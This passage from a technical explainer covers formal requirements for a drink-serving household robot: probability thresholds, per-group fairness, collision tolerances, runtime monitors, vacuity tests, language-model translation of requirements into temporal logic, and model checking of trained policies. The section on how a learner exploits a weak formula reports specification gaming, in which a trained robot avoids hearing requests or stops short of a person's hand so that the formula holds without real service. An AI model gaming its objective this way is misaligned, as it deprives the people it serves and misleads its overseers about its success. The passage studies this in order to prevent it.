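P≥0.95[…] is true or false in a state, but episodes start in many different states. By default, PRISM reports the result for a model's initial state only. The success probability over all episodes is a weighted average,

μ(s₁) p(s₁) + μ(s₂) p(s₂) + …,

where μ(s) is the probability that an episode starts in situation s, and p(s) is the success probability from there. An engineer can build μ into the model by adding an artificial initial state, from which the model moves at random to one of the real starting situations.

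Whether the robot meets the requirement can depend on the weights in μ. In the kettle example, μ puts 2% on hidden cups. If the same robot works in a crowded family kitchen where 15% of requested cups are hidden, its success probability falls from 0.968 to 0.85 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.893. It meets the 95% requirement only while hidden cups make up no more than about 5.2% of episodes. A claim that it "serves 95% of requests in time" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies μ.

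For the cup robot, that means recording how many cups there are and where they stand, which ones people ask for, where people sit and how far they can reach, how clearly they speak, how the room is lit and what else is on the counter. The frequencies of these conditions should come from observing the kitchens where the robot will work. A training simulator also draws starting situations from a distribution, but its programmers chose that distribution to help the robot learn. They may have spread cups evenly over the counter, whereas people leave them next to the sink.

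The robot's behavior can also shift the distribution. If people notice that it keeps dropping the mug with the small handle, they may stop asking for that mug, and the measured success rate will rise although the robot has learned nothing. It would be sensible to remeasure μ after a few months of use and look at requests that have become rarer.

Often nobody knows the weights exactly. PRISM also accepts models that give a probability only as an interval, and calculates the lowest and highest results compatible with it. If hidden cups make up between 1% and 8% of episodes, the robot's success probability lies between 0.934 and 0.974. Because that range extends below the required 0.95, the engineer has to improve the robot's search behind objects or find out more about the kitchens.

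### Who gets the late cups

An average can meet the threshold while a minority of users gets poor service. Suppose 90% of episodes involve users whom the robot serves in time with probability 0.99, and the other 10% involve users whom it serves in time with probability 0.60, perhaps because it recognizes their speech less accurately. The average is 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.951, so the robot passes. Yet the smaller group waits too long in 40% of its episodes and experiences more than four fifths of all failures.

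The robot could serve the smaller group even worse, missing half of their deadlines, and still reach 0.95 if it never failed anyone else. A group that accounts for at most 5% of episodes could get no timely service at all. Training to maximize the average success rate doesn't correct this by itself, because an improvement of one percentage point for the large group raises the average as much as an improvement of nine points for the small one.

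The most direct remedy is a threshold for each group:

P≥0.95[G(request → F≤300 offer)], calculated separately over the episodes of each group.

The robot above would fail at once. But somebody has to name the groups in advance and find out who belongs to them, which may involve medical information that people would rather keep private. Each group also needs enough test episodes of its own. Groups overlap, too. Five yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether a person has slurred speech or uses a wheelchair, make 32 combinations, and a larger group's average can hide poor service to one of them. If the robot cannot reach 0.95 for every group, the designers must either withhold it from people it serves well or accept a lower threshold for people it serves badly. A lower threshold, say 0.90, should at least appear in the specification, where the people affected can object to it.

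A threshold for every starting situation avoids having to name groups. PRISM has filters for this purpose. "Forall" checks that a property is true in every state of a chosen kind, while "min" returns the lowest value among them and "avg" the average. With a label "start" for the permitted starting situations, the requirement becomes

filter(forall, P≥0.95[G(request → F≤300 offer)], "start").

In a small model this takes little extra work, but a cup on a real counter can stand in infinitely many positions, and testers can try only some of them. A single hopeless arrangement, such as a cup under an upturned bowl, makes the requirement false. The engineer then has to exclude that arrangement from "start" but should keep those that are merely difficult, as with exceptions in the formula. The policy may also make most people wait longer. For example, a robot that always looks behind the kettle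 first will find more hidden cups but take longer to fetch the others.

Even that threshold relies on assumptions about how people behave during the episode. The strictest remedy is to drop these assumptions and calculate the probability of success that the robot can guarantee whatever the person does. PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM for models with several decision-makers, can express such guarantees. Without limits on the person's behaviour, the guaranteed probability for the cup robot is zero, because someone who draws their hand away each time the cup approaches can make any robot miss its deadline. With limits, for example that the hand stays still for at least three seconds in every ten, the calculation becomes informative, but it still treats the person as an opponent, although most people try to help.

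Setting thresholds for a few clearly relevant groups seems most worth the effort for a household robot. A separate list should give the success probability for each of the worst starting situations, even if no threshold applies to them.

### Choosing the 5%

The threshold has to come from outside the formula. Even in the method of Rens and colleagues, which learns a PCTL formula from states that an expert has labelled safe or dangerous, the expert is given the probability threshold and the step limit beforehand.

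Designers can start by converting the percentage into how often a user would get a late drink. Someone who asks for 20 drinks a day, one per episode, would get about one late drink a day at a failure rate of 5%, and one every five days at 1%. These figures are easier to discuss with prospective users than 0.95 and 0.99, and easier to compare with the present arrangement. If a busy care worker brings the drink late one time in six, a robot with a 5% failure rate is an improvement. Moving from 5% to 1% means eliminating four out of every five failures, and those that remain are usually the difficult ones.

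The percentage also leaves open how bad a failure is. An offer after 31 seconds counts the same as no offer at all, and a robot could satisfy the requirement while leaving 5% of people without a drink indefinitely. A second, looser deadline with a stricter threshold deals with this:

P≥0.95[G(request → F≤300 offer)] ∧ P≥0.995[G(request → F≤900 offer)].

Now 95% of episodes must have every offer within 30 seconds, and 99.5% must have every offer within 90.

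Thresholds in other fields are often much higher. In the case study by Mavridou and colleagues, an aircraft perception system must detect an intrusion on the runway within 10 time units with a probability above 0.9999. Another requirement, for detection at the next time point, uses 0.99. Such numbers are easy to get wrong in prose. The English text of one requirement in the case study gives "greater than 0.99%", where the formula has 0.9999. Taken literally, the English would accept a detector that misses 99 intrusions out of 100, so whoever approves a threshold should read it in the formula.

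### Collisions and the tolerated failure rate

G ¬collision needs a separate and much higher threshold, because a blow from a robot arm can break a wrist, while a late cup is only a nuisance. At 20 episodes a day, a threshold of 0.9999 permits one collision per robot every 500 days, or two collisions a day across a thousand robots. The designers should therefore derive the threshold from the number of injuries they could defend across all the robots in use, and they need to distinguish a light touch on the sleeve from a blow to the face.

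A single policy must also be able to meet both thresholds. Suppose a fast policy serves 97% of episodes in time and collides in 0.1% of them, while a careful one serves 93% and collides in 0.001%. The fast policy meets the 95% threshold for service but misses the 99.99% threshold for avoiding collisions, and the careful one does the reverse. Choosing between them at random doesn't help, because the robot would have to use the fast policy in at least half of all episodes to serve enough people, and in no more than about 9% to avoid enough collisions. The designers would need a better policy or a longer deadline. Some of the permitted 5% is useful here, because a robot that may occasionally be late can stop when a hand crosses its path.

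People disagree about whether a requirement should tolerate any collisions. (The deadline is technically a safety property too, but few people object to tolerating a late cup.) To critics, accepting one collision in 10,000 episodes means permitting that collision. A supplier who has met the limit also has little reason to reduce collisions further. Learning makes this worse, because if moving faster near people gets more cups delivered on time, an algorithm that maximizes timely offers within a collision limit will tend to cause as many collisions as the limit allows. The person who gets hit may never have agreed to that rate. The probabilities in published examples can look alarming when read as requirements. Rens and colleagues illustrate their method with a rule that keeps lithium and water-based substances in different trucks for 20 steps with a probability of at least 0.8. The figure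 is surely only illustrative, but as a requirement it would accept up to a one-in-five chance of the two sharing a truck.

The argument for stating a rate is that zero is unattainable. P≥1[G ¬collision] excludes every policy with any chance of a collision, and even a robot that never moves fails it, because a person can stumble into a stationary arm. An engineer can prove the formula only in a model that leaves out stumbling people and faulty sensors. The real robot still has a collision rate, but nobody has written it down. People can challenge a stated rate, and a regulator can lower it as robots improve. Aviation is strict about safety, and its runway requirements also put numbers on the failure of protective functions.

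The argument from impossibility is convincing for events that depend on sensors, materials and people, but not for the software's choice of commands. The camera can detect a hand in time only with some probability. Once it has, the software can always command the arm to slow down, so G(hand_detected → slow_command) needs no tolerance. A single violation of that rule is a programming fault that the engineers should repair, even if nobody was hurt and the collision rate is far below its limit. They should also investigate every collision, even at a rate of one in 10,000, because it may have a cause that they can remove.

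## Turning the formula into a monitor and checking it on example runs

All these thresholds are shares of episodes, so a monitor has to check whether each recorded episode satisfies the formula. The monitor is a deterministic finite automaton. It has a finite set of states, including one starting state and some accepting states, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the propositions true at the current step. It accepts a trace if it is in an accepting state after the last step. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) uses such an automaton to describe an underwater robot's task of visiting a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order.

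### A countdown from 300

To build the monitor, an engineer works out what the formula still requires after each step. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, calls this the residual formula. Suppose *request* is true at step 0 and *offer* is false. The robot then owes F≤299 offer from step 1, F≤298 offer from step 2, and so on. If *offer* is still false at step 300, the formula is false. These residuals differ only in a number, so 302 states are enough:

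- **Idle.** No request is open. This is the starting state and the only accepting one.
- **300, 299, …, 1.** A request is open, and the number is how many readings remain in which an offer would be in time. A reading without an offer lowers the number by one, and a reading with an offer returns the monitor to idle.
- **Violated.** The monitor enters this state when the countdown reaches zero, and it never leaves.

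While a countdown is running, the monitor ignores a repeated request for the same cup.

With the long steps of 7.5 seconds, the countdown starts at 4 and the monitor has six states. The table shows its runs on four traces. Each entry gives the true propositions and then the monitor's state after reading them.

| Step | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C | Trace D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | request → 4 | request → 4 | none → idle | none → idle |
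| 1 | none → 3 | none → 3 | none → idle | request → 4 |
| 2 | request → 2 | none → 2 | none → idle | none → 3 |
| 3 | none → 1 | none → 1 | none → idle | offer → idle |
| 4 | offer → idle | none → violated | none → idle | request → 4 |
| 5 | none → idle | offer → violated | none → idle | none → 3 |
| Final verdict | satisfied | violated | satisfied | violated |

While the episode is running, only "violated" is final. "Idle" and the numbers mean that the verdict is undecided, since a later request could still go unanswered. In trace A, the person repeats the request at step 2, and the offer at step 4 is just in time for the first request. In trace B, the offer comes one step too late, so the verdict stays "violated". Trace C satisfies the formula although the robot has done nothing. Trace D ends with a request still open, which is a violation under LTLf.

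### Three cups, three timers

If people can ask for a blue, a red and a green cup separately, each cup needs its own countdown timer. Each timer is either idle or at one of 300 values, so the three together have 301³, or about 27 million, combinations. Checking a recording is still easy, because the program only stores three numbers and updates them ten times a second. But when the monitor becomes part of a model, as it does in training, an algorithm may have to handle every combination of timer values for every position of the arm and the cups.

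Counting in whole seconds reduces the number of combinations. If each timer starts at 30 and drops by one at every whole second of a shared clock, the three timers have 31³ = 29,791 combinations. The shared clock must also track the current tenth of a second, which makes ten times as many, or about 298,000. This is roughly a ninetieth of the original number.

One-second ticks introduce an error of up to one second. If a request comes 0.9 seconds after the last tick, the timer first drops after only 0.1 seconds and reaches zero after 29.1. The monitor then rejects an offer at 29.5 seconds, although it is within the 30-second deadline. Starting the timers at 31 avoids this but accepts some offers that are up to a second late. For a model used in training, the stricter start at 30 seems preferable, since a policy that meets it also meets the real deadline. But with ticks of 7.5 seconds, the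 strict version can cut the deadline to little more than 22.5 seconds, and a robot that needs 25 would appear unable to meet it. The test recordings can keep the fine timers in either case.

Another remedy is to let the robot accept only one request at a time. Then 3 × 300 + 1 = 901 combinations are enough, but somebody must decide what happens to a person who asks while the robot is busy.

### Where *request* and *offer* come from

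The labelling function can be a table in a small model, but on a robot it is software that turns sound, images and forces into true or false values at every control step. In STL, a proposition is true if a function of the state reaches a threshold, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) describe in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*.

For *request*, the speech recognizer outputs the text, the time the utterance ended and a confidence score. The software sets *request* to true if the text asks for a cup and the confidence is at least, say, 0.8. With a lower threshold, the monitor starts countdowns for requests nobody made, while with a higher one it misses requests from people who speak quietly. Since the recognizer reports 1.5 seconds after the utterance ends, the monitor has to start the countdown at 285 instead of 300.

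The monitor needs several sensors to evaluate *offer*. Force sensors in the fingers show that the gripper holds something, a camera identifies the cup, and a depth camera measures the cup's distance from the person's resting hand. A sensor in the wrist detects the person's first touch.

A false *offer* is worse than a missed one. If the software misses a real offer at one step, the robot is normally still holding out the cup at the next, so the monitor returns to idle only a tenth of a second late. A single false *offer* closes the request permanently. Suppose each reading has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly making *offer* true. A request that the robot never serves runs through 301 readings, and the chance of at least one false *offer* among them is 1 − 0.999³⁰¹ ≈ 0.26, so about a quarter of such failures would pass as successes. A robot that serves 94% of requests in time and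 never serves the rest would then score 95.6% and meet the requirement.

Requiring the cup to stay within reach for a full second, or 11 readings in a row, removes nearly all independent errors of this sort. It does not remove lasting errors, such as a camera mistaking the green cup for the blue one throughout an episode. Engineers should therefore check the propositions against hand-labelled video that includes plenty of episodes in which the robot failed, because those are the episodes in which a false *offer* changes the verdict.

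### Checking the formula before use

A correct monitor for the wrong formula is no help, so the formula needs tests of its own. The simplest is to write down some traces, decide in plain English whether each should pass, and run the monitor on them. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) supplies satisfying and violating traces of this kind with its benchmark, so that a program can grade a formula without a human expert. For the cup, five traces catch most of the mistakes that are easy to make:

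| Trace | Should | A mistake that gives the opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Request at step 0, offer at step 300 | pass | F≤30, from copying "30 seconds" without converting it to steps |
| Request at step 0, no offer | fail | (G request) → F≤300 offer, from misplaced brackets |
| Request at step 0, offer at step 100 | pass | G(request ∧ F≤300 offer), from writing "and" for the arrow |
| Offer at step 0, request at step 50, no later offer | fail | F request → F offer, which ignores the order |
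| Requests at steps 0 and 200, offer at step 400 | fail | a timer that restarts at every request |

Someone other than the formula's author should write the traces, because the author is likely to repeat any misunderstanding in them.

The next test is for vacuous satisfaction, as in trace C. Bacchiani's method replaces the response with "false" and checks whether a successful trace still satisfies the formula. In the deadline formula, replacing F≤300 offer with "false" gives G(request → false), which is equivalent to G ¬request. A trace that satisfies this stricter formula contains no request, so it never needed an offer. The vacuity of a policy is the share of its successful traces that satisfy the stricter formula. In the earlier example, 60% of episodes contained no request and 95.2% satisfied the original formula, so the vacuity is 0.60 / 0.952 ≈ 0.63, which means that nearly two thirds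 of the successes give no evidence about whether the robot can serve a cup.

The test also works on formulas with exceptions. Replacing *offer* with false in G(request → F≤300 (offer ∨ cancel)) gives G(request → F≤300 cancel). The traces that still pass include those in which the person cancelled every request within the time limit. A policy so slow that people usually cancel would therefore have high vacuity, even if every episode contained a request.

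The formula must also be compatible with the side conditions. A program can check this by building one automaton for all the conditions together and searching for a path to an accepting state. Suppose a cautious engineer adds G ¬near, where *near* means that the gripper is within half a metre of a hand. An offer within 40 centimetres of the hand is then impossible, but the program treats *near* and *offer* as unrelated symbols until the engineer adds the fact G(offer → near). Even then it will find a path, namely an episode in which nobody asks for anything. To expose the conflict, the engineer has to demand a request as well:

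F request ∧ G(request → F≤300 offer) ∧ G ¬near ∧ G(offer → near).

No trace satisfies this formula. If the program finds a trace for a combination of conditions like this, the conditions don't contradict each other, but the robot may still be unable to meet them. For example, the trace could contain an offer a tenth of a second after the request, which is too fast for any robot arm.

### How a learner can exploit a weak formula

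These checks matter more for a learned policy than for a hand-written one, because training reinforces whatever behaviour earns the reward, including behaviour the designers did not foresee.

Suppose *request* depends on the robot's own microphone. A robot that waits in the far corner of the kitchen hears few requests and so misses few deadlines. If it hears none, the formula is true and the policy earns its full reward. To repair this, the engineer can use a microphone on the table to define a new proposition, *asks*, which the robot can't avoid by moving away. A second condition keeps the robot within hearing range while somebody is seated:

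G(asks → F≤300 offer) ∧ G(seated → F≤100 in_range).

It lets the robot leave for up to ten seconds at a time. Without it, people might stop asking because there is no robot to talk to, and the formula would again be true only because nobody asked. In simulated training, the designers can put a request into every episode.

A learner can also exploit a weak definition of *offer* by stopping short of the person's hand. The STL version of the deadline sets a limit of 0.4 metres, but a person with a stiff shoulder may be able to reach only 0.25. The repaired formula uses a, the reach in metres that testers have measured for the person being served:

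G(r ≥ 0.5 → F[0,29] G[0,1] (a − d ≥ 0 ∧ h ≥ 0.5)).

If people in the recordings often leave the cup in the gripper for more than five seconds after an *offer*, the definition is probably still too broad.

Bacchiani documents agents avoiding triggers in small grid worlds. In one, based on FrozenLake, an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole, and if it enters a trigger square it must later visit a reset square. Two eight-move routes reach the goal, one through both of these squares and one that avoids the trigger. Bacchiani trained 50 policies with each of three rewards. The policies rewarded only for satisfying the formula at the end were more vacuous than comparable policies, by 24 percentage points on average. Those that also received a shaping reward, based on how close the formula was to being satisfied, were 17 points less vacuous. The ordinary task reward made no clear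 difference. All the policies compared had the same satisfaction probability and task return, so the difference in vacuity could not have been detected from either measure.

In a second task, a taxi must visit a maintenance point if it ever enters a warning situation. Every trained policy avoided the warning, so the runs did not test whether the taxi would then go for maintenance. The avoidance can't be attributed to rewarding the formula, because policies trained on the plain task reward, which does not depend on the formula, also avoided the warning. FrozenLake is better evidence that the choice of reward can favour policies that satisfy the formula only by avoiding its trigger, though it is very different from a robot that avoids thirsty people. Bacchiani recommends adding scenarios that force the trigger to occur, which for the cup robot means episodes in which somebody always asks.

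Bacchiani proves that weakening a clause, retraining and comparing the two policies can mislead an engineer about whether the clause changed what the policy learned. If some policy satisfies the stronger formula with certainty, it also satisfies the weaker one with certainty, so it is optimal for both. Any difference between the two trained policies may then be an accident of training.

### Formulas learned from examples

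An engineer can try to infer a formula from examples instead of writing it. The algorithm of Rens and colleagues generates candidate formulas and uses a model of the system to work out which states satisfy each one. It keeps the candidates that hold in every state an expert labelled safe and in none labelled dangerous.

Each candidate has the form P≥α[F≤k φ] or P≥α[G≤k φ], where φ is a list of facts joined by "and". This covers P≥0.95[F≤300 offer] but not the deadline formula, which contains an "if" and puts one temporal operator inside another. The labels would also be hard to get, because for each arrangement of cups the expert would have to judge whether the robot can make an offer within 30 seconds with a probability of at least 0.95. An expert who could do that reliably would have little need for the formula. Rens and colleagues tested the method only on a synthetic domain.

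Watanabe and colleagues instead learn an automaton from recorded demonstrations. Their algorithm merges states that appear to play the same role, so the automaton also accepts sequences nobody demonstrated. Too much merging can admit unsafe sequences, so the algorithm applies hand-written safety conditions throughout learning. In the experiments, the learned automata never included unsafe behaviour. The automaton also assigns probabilities to its transitions, which represent how the demonstrators prefer to do the task. A second algorithm calculates strategies that complete the task whatever the environment does, each with a different trade-off between those preferences and the robot's costs.

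For the cup, a few demonstrations could teach the order of events, from request to grasp to offer, but not the deadline. If the demonstrators took between 8 and 14 seconds, their traces wouldn't show whether 25 seconds would be acceptable or 40 too long. The limit would have to be one of the hand-written safety conditions, which is possible in principle because a deadline is a safety property.

### Formulas translated by language models

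A language model can turn an English sentence into a formula in seconds, but how often the formula is right depends heavily on the sentence. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from software documents and judged the 450 resulting formulas by hand. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated random formulas, put them into English and asked models to translate them back. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) used robot commands and some of Bayat's sentences. Only *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested STL, which includes durations and physical units. The table shows the best result for a general-purpose model in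 each test.

| Test | Material | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 requirements from software documents | GPT 5.2 | 83% |
| Bayat and colleagues | 1,475 formulas, each in four wordings | Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% |
| Schön and colleagues | 678 robot commands | Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% |
| Schön and colleagues | 1,992 sentences from Bayat's data | Claude Opus 5.5 | 74% |
| Schön and colleagues | 599 commands for a mine rover | Claude Opus 5.5 | 97% |
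| Ye and colleagues | 100 English requirements with times and units, judged by people | Claude Opus 4.7 | 53% |

The rover's commands combine a few known patterns over a fixed list of 36 propositions, and the cup robot's requirements could be just as regular. But the cup robot's requirements also contain a time limit that somebody has to convert into steps, and such conversions make Ye and colleagues' material difficult. Newer models may do better on that material than Claude Opus 4.7. Some of the errors also come from the English sentences. Bayat and colleagues had to rewrite 29% of their paraphrases after a manual review, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points.

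Schön and colleagues also built a much smaller translator that runs on the robot itself. For regular commands, it answers fixed questions, such as whether the robot must never enter some place, and a program inserts the answers into ready-made patterns. It translated 95% of the rover commands correctly and took little more than a second for each on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer the size of a bank card. The result is always a well-formed formula, but it will be wrong if the command fits none of the patterns.

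A well-formed formula may still not have the intended meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a system that combines a language model with logical checks. Of the formulas the system produced, 86% were well formed, satisfiable and non-trivial, but only 28% had the intended meaning.

Newcomb and Ochoa describe a typical error. A requirement allowed manual override except under two conditions, and one model wrote, in effect, "if neither condition holds, override is permitted". This formula is true even when somebody overrides the system under a forbidden condition. The same error for the cup robot would be to translate "don't offer the cup if it is too hot" as G((request ∧ ¬hot) → F≤300 offer), which still allows the robot to offer a cup that is too hot. The earlier pair of formulas for hot drinks has the same problem, because it requires a warning but doesn't forbid the offer. Adding G(hot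 → ¬offer) fixes it. Models also often chose propositions badly, so Newcomb and Ochoa suggest giving the model a fixed list. For the cup robot, that list would contain *request*, *holding* and *offer* with their definitions.

Bayat and colleagues translate each formula back into English by fixed rules and ask the user to confirm it. A user who reads "offer holds within 30 steps" may well notice that 30 steps are only 3 seconds, but will probably take "offer" in its everyday sense and so miss a bad definition of it.

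An engineer can also ask for several drafts of the formula and compare them. Drafts that are written differently can mean the same thing, which is partly why GPT 5.2, the most accurate model on the first attempt in Newcomb and Ochoa's test, was also the least consistent. Programs such as Spot, which Bayat and Schön both use, can decide whether two LTL formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, some trace satisfies one and violates the other. The engineer then only has to decide whether the robot behaved correctly in that trace, and can add the trace to the tests.

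## Calculating the success probability from a model

A monitor can check an episode only after the robot has run it, but a computer can calculate the success probability before the robot has served anyone, using a model of what each action leads to. This method is called probabilistic model checking. Its answer is exact for the model, but can be badly wrong for the robot if the model leaves out a way the robot can fail.

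### Working backwards from the deadline

Suppose the cup robot has 30 seconds, enough for four attempts of 7.5 seconds each, and before each attempt it chooses to be quick or careful. In a quick attempt, it grabs the cup straight away. It offers the cup with probability 0.7, drops it where it can't retrieve it with probability 0.1, and misses it with probability 0.2, in which case it can try again. In a careful attempt, it looks for the handle first. It offers the cup with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it on the counter.

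The better choice depends on how much another attempt would be worth, so the calculation starts at the deadline and works back. Let Vₙ(s) be the highest probability of an offer in time from state s with n attempts left. It is 1 if the robot has already offered the cup and 0 if it has dropped it. It is also 0 if the cup is still on the counter and no attempts are left. In all other cases,

Vₙ(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₙ₋₁(s′),

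where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and maxₐ picks the action with the highest result. While the cup is on the counter, a quick attempt is therefore worth 0.7 + 0.2 Vₙ₋₁ and a careful one 0.5 + 0.5 Vₙ₋₁.

| Attempts left | Quick | Careful | Best value | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | quick |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | careful |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.925 | 0.925 | careful |
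| 4 | 0.885 | 0.9625 | 0.9625 | careful |

Each row uses the best value from the row above. A quick attempt has a 0.2 higher chance of succeeding at once, while a careful one has a 0.3 higher chance of leaving the robot another try. Being careful is therefore better only if that further try succeeds with probability above two thirds. On the last attempt the robot should be quick, because there is no further try.

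The best policy is careful three times and then quick, and it slightly exceeds the 95% requirement. A robot that is always quick succeeds with probability 0.8736 and one that is always careful with probability 0.9375, so both fail the requirement. Choosing randomly between the two, with the same odds before every attempt, also gives at most 0.9375. A policy can reach 0.95 only if its choices depend on how much time is left.

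When the best policy succeeds, the robot offers the item after 13.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.3 seconds for the robot that is always quick.

The table also shows that a quick first attempt lowers the robot's success probability to 0.885, even if the robot does everything right afterwards. A component that blocks actions during service can use such values to decide which ones to block.

This method, called backward recursion, avoids comparing every plan. Four attempts with two actions each allow 16 plans, few enough to compare by hand, but 300 control steps with two actions each allow 2³⁰⁰. The recursion needs only two values per step for each state.

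The calculation so far assumes that the person asks once, at the start. For the full deadline formula, the engineer pairs each state of the model with a state of the monitor, such as "cup in the gripper, 140 readings left". The recursion then starts at the end of the episode, where a pair has value 1 if the monitor is idle and 0 otherwise. This gives the per-episode probability, because an episode satisfies the formula exactly when the monitor is idle at the end.

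The number of states often makes the calculation impractical, while the number of steps rarely does. An arm with seven joints and 20 positions per joint has 1.28 billion positions, even before the model includes any objects. Engineers can avoid this by modelling each whole attempt, or each journey between rooms, as a single step and summarizing what happens during it in a few probabilities.

### The same calculation in PRISM

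In PRISM, the example takes a few lines:

```
mdp
module cup
  s : [0..2] init 0;  // 0 = on counter, 1 = offered, 2 = dropped
  [quick]   s=0 -> 0.7:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2) + 0.2:(s'=0);
  [careful] s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=1) + 0.5:(s'=0);
  [done]    s>0 -> 1:(s'=s);
endmodule
label "offer" = s=1;
```

The words in square brackets name the actions, and s' is the value of s after the attempt. The query for the highest success probability is

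```
Pmax=? [ F<=4 "offer" ]
```

and its result is 0.9625. With Pmin in place of Pmax, the result is 0.87, which belongs to the worst policy, two quick attempts followed by two careful ones. PRISM therefore reports that P>=0.95 [ F<=4 "offer" ] is false, since on an MDP it reads the bound as a demand on every policy.

If the engineer leaves out "<=4", the highest probability rises to 1, because a robot that is always careful will eventually succeed. Always being careful is the best policy without a deadline, but it doesn't meet the requirement with the deadline. In the PRISM tutorial *Robot navigation*, the best move also depends on the deadline. A robot on a grid of six squares must reach one of two goal squares within k moves without entering a hazardous square. Working through the exercise by hand gives highest probabilities of 0.5, 0.74 and 0.86 for k = 1, 2 and 3. In the middle square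 of the bottom row, the best choice with one move left is to go west, which reaches a goal with probability 0.6. With two moves left, going east and then north succeeds with probability 0.9, while trying west twice succeeds with probability 0.84.

Researchers have used plans from such models to control real service robots. Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots*, modelled an office building as a map of places. Each journey between two places has a probability of success and an expected duration, and both depend on the time of day. The robot's tasks are formulas whose success can be confirmed after finitely many steps, such as visiting every office for a security check. Some doors may be closed, so no policy can guarantee that the robot will finish. In order of priority, the planner therefore maximizes the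 probability of completing the task, maximizes the progress made if completion is impossible, and minimizes the expected time.

The second aim would be useful for the cup robot. Once the deadline has passed, every action has the value 0 in the recursion, so maximizing the success probability no longer requires the robot to bring the cup. If progress also counted, the robot would still bring it, though late. The order of the first and third aims suits the cup robot less well. Lacerda and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier one that keeps the probability above a threshold the designer must choose beforehand. The cup robot's designers have already chosen 0.95, so they could look for the fastest policy that keeps the success probability above that threshold.

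### Checking a trained network

The Pmax query evaluates the best policy in the model, not the network that the robot will run. To check the network, an engineer fixes it as the policy. This removes the choice of action and turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which has only states and the probabilities of moving between them. The recursion is the same, except that it no longer takes a maximum over actions.

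Many trained networks output a probability for each action, and the robot picks one at random accordingly. If π(a | s) is the probability that the network picks action a in state s, the chain has the probabilities

P(s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over the actions. Suppose a network picks "quick" with probability 0.3 and "careful" with probability 0.7 before every attempt. The chance of an offer at each attempt is then 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.56. The chance of a drop is 0.03, and the chance of another try is 0.41. Over four attempts the success probability is 0.922, so this network fails.

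*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) describes a program that does this with Storm, a model checker similar to PRISM. The program starts in the initial state and queries the network for its action probabilities. It adds every state those actions can lead to, and repeats this until no new states appear. The number of layers and neurons doesn't limit the program because it uses only the network's outputs. Gross and Spieker tested it on networks they had trained for three simple games.

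| Game | Event | States | Seconds | Using only the likeliest action | Actual policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | a chicken crosses a road safely | 496 | 11 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Avoidance | a collision within 100 steps | 15,625 | 1,325 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Crazy Climber | a falling object hits the climber | 40,960 | 1,313 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The fifth column comes from an older shortcut that follows only the network's most probable action in each state. In Crazy Climber, the shortcut showed no risk of a collision, but the policy that samples actions from the network's probabilities was certain to have one eventually. For the cup network above, the shortcut would give 0.9375, the value for always being careful, instead of 0.922. The shortcut is the right check if the robot always takes the most probable action in service, but if the robot samples its actions, engineers should include that sampling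 in the check.

The Crazy Climber check took 22 minutes, nearly all of it spent building the chain. Without the network, Storm built and checked a model with the same 40,960 states in 0.4 seconds. For the cup robot, a model of that size with a 301-value countdown would have room for only 136 combinations of arm, cup and person. The method also requires discrete states and actions, whereas joint angles vary continuously. The policy must depend only on the current state, so the method can't check a network with a memory of earlier steps, but it can check one that receives the time left as an input.

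Most tools for verifying trained networks solve an easier problem than calculating the success probability. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes step-wise methods, which examine a single decision, from multi-step methods, which follow the robot and its surroundings over time. A step-wise tool could prove that the cup robot's network never commands a fast movement when the camera shows a hand nearby, even if every distance reading is off by a centimetre. That would suit the rule G(hand_detected → slow_command), which permits no exceptions. It can't prove that the robot will meet the deadline, because that depends on a sequence of decisions.

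Multi-step methods can, but the survey's overview includes only three. Marzari and colleagues name the growth in the number of states as the main obstacle, and the field has no standard benchmarks for comparing such methods. Most of them also assume that the engineer knows how the surroundings respond to each action, but nobody can supply good equations for the person reaching for the cup, as a manufacturer can for the robot arm.

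*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prove that a robot with continuous states will meet a deadline, though not when its policy is a neural network. The policies are decision trees, which choose an action by comparing one measurement at a time with a fixed limit. The verifier starts with the set of all starting states and splits it wherever the tree switches to a different action. It then moves each piece forward by one step and discards the pieces that lie wholly inside the goal. If no piece remains after n steps, the policy reaches the goal in time from every starting state.

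In a test of this kind by König and colleagues, a car had to rock its way out of a valley within 200 steps. None of the 12 original trees passed. The researchers then retrained them, starting half of the practice runs from positions where the proof had failed. Of 60 retraining runs, 53 ended with a complete proof, compared with 46 when all practice runs started from ordinary positions. A failed proof can be a false alarm, because the verifier slightly enlarges the pieces as it moves them, but in this task 98.6% of the regions without a proof contained a starting position from which the car did miss the deadline.

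This is the deadline formula with certainty in place of 95% and a threshold for every starting situation. The verifier needs exact dynamics with no randomness, so it can't handle a mug that slips one time in ten. It also needs a lot of memory. On a second task, balancing a pole on a cart for 200 steps, it never completed a proof, though it verified the final policies for an average of at least 92.7 steps.

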